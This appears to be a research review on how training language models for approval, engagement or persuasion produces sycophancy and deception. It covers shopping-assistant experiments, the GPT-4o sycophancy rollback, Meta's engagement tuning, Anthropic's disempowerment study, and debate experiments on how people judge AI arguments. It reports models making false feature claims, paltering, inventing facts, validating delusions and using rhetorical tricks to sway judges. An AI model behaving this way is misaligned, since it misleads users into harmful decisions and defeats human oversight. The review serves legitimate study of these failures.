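### Satisfied shoppers and poor purchases

Two papers from Princeton and Berkeley connect the same kind of training to real people's decisions. In the earlier one, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants based on Llama 2 and Llama 3. A customer wants a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see the full specifications.

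The training rewarded assistants for leaving customers satisfied at the end of the conversation. The papers call this RLHF, but the feedback came from another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which simulated the customers. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then varied the information the assistants had about the cheapest product and recorded how often they claimed that it had the feature the customer wanted. The table gives the results for the Llama 3 version.

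| What the assistant knew about the product | Claimed it had the feature, before training | Claimed it had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually claimed that the product had the feature, even when it had no information or knew that the feature was missing. The customer could therefore learn much less from a positive answer. If the three cases were equally common, a positive answer would have been true 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards.

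The researchers also tested whether the assistant had lost track of the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the product and read off the probability it gave to each answer, as a measure of what it internally treated as true. Their "Bullshit Index" is

1 − |correlation between that probability and what the assistant claims|

An index of 0 means the claims depend entirely on the internal probability, and 1 means they are unrelated to it. (A model that always stated the opposite of what its internal probability indicated would also score 0.) After training, the index rose by 0.285. The assistant's knowledge had not deteriorated much, but it had less influence on what the assistant told customers.

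Paltering, or misleading someone with true but selective statements, also increased by 57.8% in the shopping conversations. For example, a model might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering was associated with a larger loss of value to the customer than any other tactic the researchers measured, including claims without evidence. It increased by only 7.9% on a wider set of tasks outside shopping, which was the task used in training.

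The figures on paltering are less reliable than those on false claims. A language model labelled the text for paltering, and when people labelled the same kinds of text, they agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. It is much easier to check a factual claim, such as whether a product has 8K resolution.

*RLHS* also tested two assistants on 200 real people, who each received a shopping requirement and talked to one of the assistants. One assistant was trained on immediate satisfaction, and the other on satisfaction after the simulated customer learned how the purchase turned out.

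| Measure | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first assistant did worse than if they had bought nothing, which had a value of 0. Users rated the two assistants almost equally until the researchers told them whether the product met their requirement. Ratings collected at the end of the conversation, as chatbot ratings usually are, would not have shown that one assistant was much worse.

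This is the clearest evidence that training on satisfaction can lead real people into bad decisions that they do not notice at the time. Nobody in the human study used the assistant from before training, so the study compares the two kinds of training but does not measure how much damage the first one did. Participants also bought imaginary products in ten scenarios and received prepared answers instead of talking freely with the assistant.

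### Rewards for winning over an audience

Two further projects trained models to influence simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for sales, votes and social media engagement. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation almost tripled, rising by 188.6%. These increases occurred even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

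*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for how far they changed a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, one model's invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. The model used false information less often with a neutral listener, so the listener's resistance seems to have encouraged fabrication.

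The effect may be smaller with real audiences. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected chatbot replies that were likely to change real people's political opinions, the share of accurate claims fell by only about two percentage points. This may be partly because choosing among a model's existing replies is weaker optimisation than retraining the model, but simulated listeners may also be easier to persuade with invented facts than people are.

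Developers increasingly train models using an AI judge that is given written criteria for a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria can encourage sycophancy. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were especially likely to make a judge favour agreement, then trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the criteria that emphasised these values. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so kindness in the criteria doesn't reliably produce flattery. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a second model that argues back may make an AI judge harder to exploit.

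### Training on real people's ratings

*PRISM-X* is the main recent experiment in which real people both rated the answers used for training and tested the resulting models. Its ratings come from 2023, when 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models about their values, controversial subjects and whatever else they liked. They gave over 68,000 ratings on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

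Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further. Their method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely without a separate reward model. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a profile of each rater. Two years after the original study, 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original model, and a model given a description of the participant.

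People preferred the two versions trained on ratings. Those versions were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Learning individual profiles added little to approval, so most of the gain came from qualities that many people liked.

These results support the first two steps in the path from approval to harm. Training on real ratings increased sycophancy, and people chose the more sycophantic models. The starting model had already been through Meta's preference training, so this increase was in addition to any effect of that training.

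The researchers did not train a version on the same answers with the ratings shuffled, so part of the change might come from exposure to the style of other chatbots rather than from people's preferences. They also measured what participants liked, but not whether they ended up with worse beliefs or decisions. A more sycophantic model may have given better answers in other ways, which would also explain why people preferred it.

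### From approval to misled people

No single experiment covers the whole process, from real people's approval through training to real people being misled. Each of the main experiments covers a different part.

| Experiment | Who gave the approval used in training | Largest model trained | Effect on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | People, through reward models that lacked the story | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Accepted more wrong answers |
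| Wen and colleagues, programming | Nobody (two simple tests stood in for evaluators) | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Accepted more wrong programs |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Not tested |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customers | Llama 3, 8 billion | Made poor choices and regretted them |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 real people | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Preferred the more sycophantic models, harm not measured |

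The best-supported finding is that models trained on a flawed reward learn to exploit whatever the reward does not check. Different teams found this with different models and methods, and the before-and-after comparison in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* fits this pattern. The corrected reading experiment limits the finding, because training may mainly make a model more accurate when the reward can distinguish a right answer and the model can find it.

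It is less certain how often real people's approval has the flaws these experiments assumed. The worst behaviour came from training on simulated feedback that the researchers had designed to be exploitable. The documented changes from real ratings are milder, though OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update suggests that users' clicks can push a commercial model noticeably towards sycophancy.

All the models in the table are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Current models are right far more often, which leaves fewer errors for people to accept. But their remaining errors are likely to be on harder questions, where people are least able to check them, so the results could change in either direction.

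Finishing the reading experiment would be the easiest way to fill part of the gap. Researchers could take the questions that the corrected model got wrong both before and after training, and show people its arguments from both stages. If people accepted the later arguments more often, the original claim would hold under realistic training. If they did not, the rise in the false positive rate would appear to result from the missing stories.

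## What deployed systems show

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. This is the best-documented case of a commercial chatbot becoming more sycophantic after training on clicks from real users. In the experiments on thumbs-up training, language models had simulated the users.

OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

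### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI published two accounts within about a week of the release. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The second account, dated 2 May, is more detailed and less certain about the cause. The update combined several changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

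| Subject | What OpenAI reported as fact | What it only suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Training as a whole | The update combined several changes | Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | They became an additional reward, and such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers | They probably amplified the shift |
| Memory | It made sycophancy worse in some cases | It may have contributed, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect |

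OpenAI could have tested its suspicion about the clicks by training a version of the update without the new reward and comparing the two models, but neither account reports such a comparison.

The accounts are more informative about the checks before release. OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, and their clicks, choices between answers and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' concerns.

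Approval therefore influenced the update twice, as a reward in training and as a reason for release. This made the user trial a poor safeguard, because if people tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, a model trained on those clicks will also do well in a trial that counts them.

The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

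It isn't clear why the trial users liked a model that OpenAI had to withdraw within days. The company's first account suggests that people may enjoy a flattering answer but tire of flattery over many conversations. Users in a small trial also see only their own conversations, while the public can compare answers and notice that ChatGPT praises everyone. A smaller increase in sycophancy might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

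OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Neither account includes measurements of how sycophantic the update was or what happened to people who followed its advice.

### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

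When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers.

These users may have missed being flattered. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises an earlier test by Kirgis and colleagues that gives this interpretation some support. A language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and the researchers scored the replies for open praise and sycophancy, with 3 as the highest intensity. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

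But users may also have had good reasons to want GPT-4o back. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier, so they weren't losing that version. Someone who had learned how to get good drafts from GPT-4o had to start again with a model that responded differently. Others may have liked its warmth without letting it influence their conclusions, which would not count as exploitation. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who preferred the flattering AI often felt that it understood them. Feeling understood can be valuable in itself, especially to someone with few people to talk to.

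The protest can't show how common each reason was, because the protesters were self-selected and knew which model they were asking for. A blind test could separate the reasons by having users try GPT-4o and a version that had the same warmth and writing style but agreed with them less often. If users were equally happy with both, flattery was not the reason they missed GPT-4o.

### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on clicks

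Meta lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, with the explicit aim of increasing engagement. They trained programs to predict how a user would react to a message, for instance whether the user would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These two predictions largely agreed with the main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators. The team still decided not to use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because it had found four biases:

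- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but clicked on the final answer. The program therefore favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Users typically clicked at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative clicks from others. The program could predict a click from the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
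- The program gave too much weight to signs that the user was already satisfied before the latest reply.

Because of the second bias, clicks can encourage flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose a character helps someone plan a trip, and the person clicks thumbs-up on its last message, which thanks them for a lovely chat. The person is pleased with the plan, but the program learns to associate the click with the thanks. A model trained on the program's predictions would then learn to thank and praise people more, whether or not it had helped them. Nie and colleagues compare this to the problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

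The team instead used the click predictions more cautiously, to help select training examples. A model wrote several replies to each prompt, a reward model ranked them with the click predictions as additional scores, and the best replies became training examples. Predicted clicks could therefore influence which replies the model imitated, but the team did not use reinforcement learning to keep increasing them.

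The twelfth version had been optimised too much. On users' conversations, the reward model rated this version's replies higher than those of the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Emoji use rose sharply. When real users tried this version, the number of people using the characters barely changed, but how much they used them fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a figure above 65% as a warning sign.

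A rise in a habit during training doesn't prove that the reward favoured it. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input. The average emoji count in the chatbot's output still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. A chatbot might pick up flattery in the same way if its training conversations contain a lot of it.

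Meta tested new versions by randomly giving some users the new model for a week while others kept the old one, which makes the results better evidence of cause and effect than most data from deployed systems. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much active users used them. The tests don't show whether people benefited, since someone may return because a character is funny, because it is comforting or because it always agrees with them. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The team counted this as an improvement but did not report how much of the increase was flattery.

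### Tuning Llama 4 for a public vote

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. But the version that earned this score was not the one Meta had released to the public. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta described the tested version in its fine print as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all types of custom variants.

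LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving the experimental version. Its answers were consistently longer, had more formatting and often included emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena also scored the public version, which did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

This is close to a useful experiment, because the same kind of voter judged two versions of one model, and the version tuned for human preference did much better. It is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes. However, these accounts don't describe how Meta tuned it, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from training and how much from choosing the most popular of its many private versions.

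Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Large developers also have more of this data to train on. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

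A higher win rate can still reflect better answers to the kinds of questions visitors ask. Adjusting for emotional tone lowered the experimental Maverick's rank, which suggests that style was part of its appeal. Experts could check the facts in the comparisons that LMArena released to see whether voters often chose the experimental version's wrong answers over correct ones.

### Harmful conversations that users rated highly

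The largest study of possible harm to real users comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values.

To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations in place of researchers. A small model first removed conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, or if the user left moral judgements or decisions across many areas of life to Claude. Anthropic gives these approximate rates.

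| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe in at least one category, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% for software development. When beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and Claude rarely invented false information. In some conversations, it answered claims of persecution or divine identity with "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it.

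The rates for severe cases are rough. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. False alarms can also greatly inflate the rates of rare categories. If the model had wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

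Some conversations showed signs of actual harm, not just potential harm. In about one in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had gone on to end relationships or confront people. In about one in 5,600, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

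The researchers then examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. The pattern was the same across topics, so it wasn't merely a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones. Other differences, such as the user's mood or the length of the conversation, could still explain it, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

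Ratings were different where there were signs that harm had already occurred:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had made a judgement against their own values | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

The high and low ratings come from different conversations, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time, so the ratings do not show that people approve of bad advice until they act on it and then change their minds. The researchers also often identified regretted actions by statements of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition". People who write that are unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings result partly from how the researchers identified these cases.

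The same problem affects the high ratings for false beliefs, because the signs of such beliefs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Even so, this result shows a serious weakness in using clicks as feedback. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so the developer can't learn of it from their ratings.

A developer that trained directly on these clicks might therefore make such conversations more common. In a small test, Anthropic's preference model, which learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did little to increase or reduce the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and the researchers used the preference model to pick the best from batches of different sizes. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the batches grew.

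The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next, so increasing sycophancy is not an obvious explanation. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. The increase also became sharper around the release of two new models. The researchers could not separate these possible causes.

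### Different answers on the website

Most people use a chatbot through an app or website, but researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model directly. A review of 113 sycophancy studies found that 96% relied mainly on APIs. Klem and Peters found that testing a model through an API can produce quite different results from testing it through an app or website.

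Researchers sent the same prompts to four models through their APIs and websites and collected 57,000 responses. One set of prompts consisted of 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. GPT-4o checked whether each response validated the author, softened its criticism or accepted the author's description of events. The other set presented 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side. A model counted as morally sycophantic if it told both sides that they were not at fault.

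| Model | Sycophantic responses through the API | Sycophantic responses on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some individual differences were larger than the averages. DeepSeek told both sides that they were not at fault in 82.3% of conflicts through its API, but in 43.0% on its website. For ChatGPT, this rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website than through the API. Websites consistently produced more softened criticism. By contrast, in the earlier test by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o praised users more through the API than in ChatGPT.

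Random variation is unlikely to explain the main results, because Klem and Peters submitted every prompt to the websites three times and reached the same conclusion each time in 15 of 16 comparisons. But some of what they counted as sycophancy may be ordinary tact, especially validation and softened criticism. The test that presented both sides of a conflict is more convincing, because it is usually inconsistent to tell both sides that they are not at fault.

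The design can't show what causes the differences. Websites may add hidden instructions, safety filters or other features, and developers can change these without retraining the model. OpenAI did so when it rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt on the Sunday before it withdrew the update. Sycophantic answers on a website therefore don't prove that training on approval made the underlying model sycophantic. Approval could still have shaped those answers if the developer chose the website's instructions by testing which ones users liked.

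Whatever the cause, a study that tests only the API may underestimate how much flattery the public receives from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and overestimate how often DeepSeek's website takes both sides.

### Missing control groups and limited access to data

Evidence from deployed systems covers people with real problems and companies with commercial reasons to please them. It also reveals rare cases that an experiment with a thousand participants might miss, such as a severe distortion of beliefs that occurs in one conversation in 1,300.

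The published evidence, however, does not combine a control group with a measure of harm. Meta assigned users at random but measured engagement rather than harm. Anthropic looked for harm but had no comparable group of users who received different replies. A company could do both by giving some users a less flattering version of its chatbot and asking both groups a few weeks later how their decisions had turned out. Nobody would receive more flattery than they already do, so this would be easier to justify than an experiment that deliberately misleads people.

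Outsiders can't run such a test because companies control the chatbots and the conversation records. They also decide which results to publish. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, for instance, depends on training data and user trials that nobody else can examine.

In a pilot programme described by Anthropic (2026), three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude.

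A group at Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. This suggests that users who send Claude's messages word for word are not typical. In early results from a group at Oxford, users tended to have more positive feelings when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so Claude may have been responding to the user's mood as well as influencing it.

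The research groups never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the groups received only categories and percentages. They could test their questions on a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to its own users' conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations behind a category.

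## Can people judge an AI that argues with them?

Conversation records from deployed chatbots rarely show whether an answer was right, so researchers who study scalable oversight use questions with known answers. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In these experiments, an AI argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the researchers measure how often a less informed person, the judge, reaches the right verdict.

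### Consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary feedback

In consultancy, a single expert (the consultant) argues for one answer, and the judge can question the consultant before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In both, a judge who can't check everything has to evaluate an answer using information selected by the consultant or model. To make judging harder, the researchers randomly choose which of two answers the consultant must defend, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and tries to hide that it's wrong. A model trained with RLHF may mislead people less often, and may do so without being instructed to.

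A chatbot user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

Debate adds a second expert, who argues for the opposing answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. In the reading example with the misplaced quotation, the judge of a consultancy has to suspect the quotation and ask where it comes from. In debate, the opponent has also read the passage and can win by pointing out that the quotation is misplaced. Training a model to win such debates should therefore stop rewarding misplaced quotations. This works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute and the judge recognises a good refutation.

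A simple formula shows what a persuasive consultant does to a judge. Let a be the share of right consultants whom the judge believes, and b the share of wrong ones, which is the false positive rate. When the consultant is right half the time,

accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

Suppose a judge believes the consultant with probability a when it argues for the right answer and probability b when it argues for the wrong one. If the consultant argues for each equally often, a judge who always believes it has a = b = 1 and an accuracy of 50%. A more persuasive consultant may raise both a and b, and accuracy falls if b rises more than a.

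### The first results

Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Experts could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges, and GPT-4 played the experts in some sessions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question, with AI models as the experts and a separate group of trained human judges. The table shows how often people chose the right answer in each project.

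| Experiment | Experts | Debate | Consultancy | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so much less often. Judges reached the right verdict in 87% of the sessions in which it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% of those in which it defended a right one. Debate had no advantage with GPT-4 because there was little deception for an opponent to expose.

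The mistakes also differed between consultancy and debate. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilful experts to make consultancy worse and debate better.

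Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by varying how persuasive the experts were. In the strongest versions, a second model picked the most convincing of 16 arguments for each turn (best-of-N selection). More persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy, which means b rose more than a in the formula. The researchers suggest this happened because models already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In debates, selection helped the side with the right answer more, so more persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy.

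Both trends come from AI judges. The human judges saw only strong experts, so the experiment doesn't show how people's accuracy would change as experts became more persuasive.

Letting the human judges question the experts did not make the judges more accurate in debates. Their confidence, however, tended to indicate whether they were right. In non-interactive debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

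Judges in the debates also had help from the software that checked quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge couldn't find out. People rarely have such a tool when they ask a chatbot a question.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. But when the experts had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

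### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have prior opinions about the questions they ask a chatbot, unlike questions about the plot of a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Each person gave a first verdict, took part in a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite, and then gave a final verdict.

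Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. The small change after consultancy is the net result of large movements in both directions, because the consultant was wrong about half the time.

| Judge's first verdict | Consultant's position | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
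| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

Half the judges who started with the right verdict gave it up when the consultant argued against it. If we weight the rows by number of sessions, a right consultant raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and a wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37%. Judges therefore accepted the wrong consultant's position 63% of the time. A chatbot that was right nine times in ten would make such judges more accurate on average, but they would still accept most of its errors.

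Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right verdict into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. These judges' final verdicts were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference in final verdicts was 4.7 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Each group was about seven points more accurate after a debate than before it.

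The two groups started with similar accuracy, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic hardly predicted whether they would judge a specific claim correctly. The experiment is therefore a milder test of strong prior beliefs than its recruitment suggests.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) linked the prior belief more closely to the question, using ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. For example, someone who believed that supersonic aircraft never existed might have to choose between two statements about past American policy on them, only one of which fitted that belief. About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief.

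Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words per side, and also played the consultant. The 507 participants were split across five conditions. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy. Two of the groups then went on to a discussion.

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
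| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a later discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, with a later discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). It is also the least typical of the four debate results, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its first answers were probably unlucky guesses, and when people guess again, their scores tend to move back towards 50% even if they have learned nothing.

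The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. In a group that small, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the 48.8% after consultancy. The other three groups all started near 50% and improved, which makes a real benefit more likely, but their gains were smaller, at 4 to 11 points.

Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. But when Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group decisions by voting, with more weight for confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. One weakness in every condition is that the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and no specialists checked them.

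### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In these experiments, both sides of a debate had the same instructions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when only one side uses a rhetorical trick. AI models argued over two suspects in each of four short detective mysteries with known solutions: the real culprit and the innocent person readers most often blamed. Both sides had to keep to the facts of the story.

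The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches with one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on early information, adding length, using professional-sounding jargon, or relying on logical fallacies. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. The altered side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, either altered or unaltered, and decided who was guilty, earning an extra $0.50 for a correct verdict.

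The rhetorical changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Averaged over both speaking positions, people chose that side about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The shift occurred whether or not the altered side was right.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, each based on a fraction of the participants. The data therefore support the claim that such techniques work as a group, but can't show which ones work or whether one works better than another. The largest estimate was for length, which fits the finding that people trust longer explanations more.

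The researchers also filtered the altered debates. Six AI models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore reflect tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and an unfiltered set might have had less effect. But the filter also makes the result more worrying for training, because it suggests that a developer who optimises arguments to persuade AI judges could end up with some that also work on people.

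After giving their verdict, only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a trick may help people resist it, but participants were asked only after their verdict, so they may also have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

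Speaking order also seemed to matter. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, which means about six in ten sided with the first speaker either way. But there were only four mysteries, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the side that spoke first may have had the stronger case.

### Whether the results conflict

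Rahman et al. and Carro et al. asked whether judges become more accurate after a debate between evenly matched sides. Liu et al. asked whether a judge's verdict changes when one side presents its case differently. Debate could make judges more accurate on average and still leave them open to manipulation.

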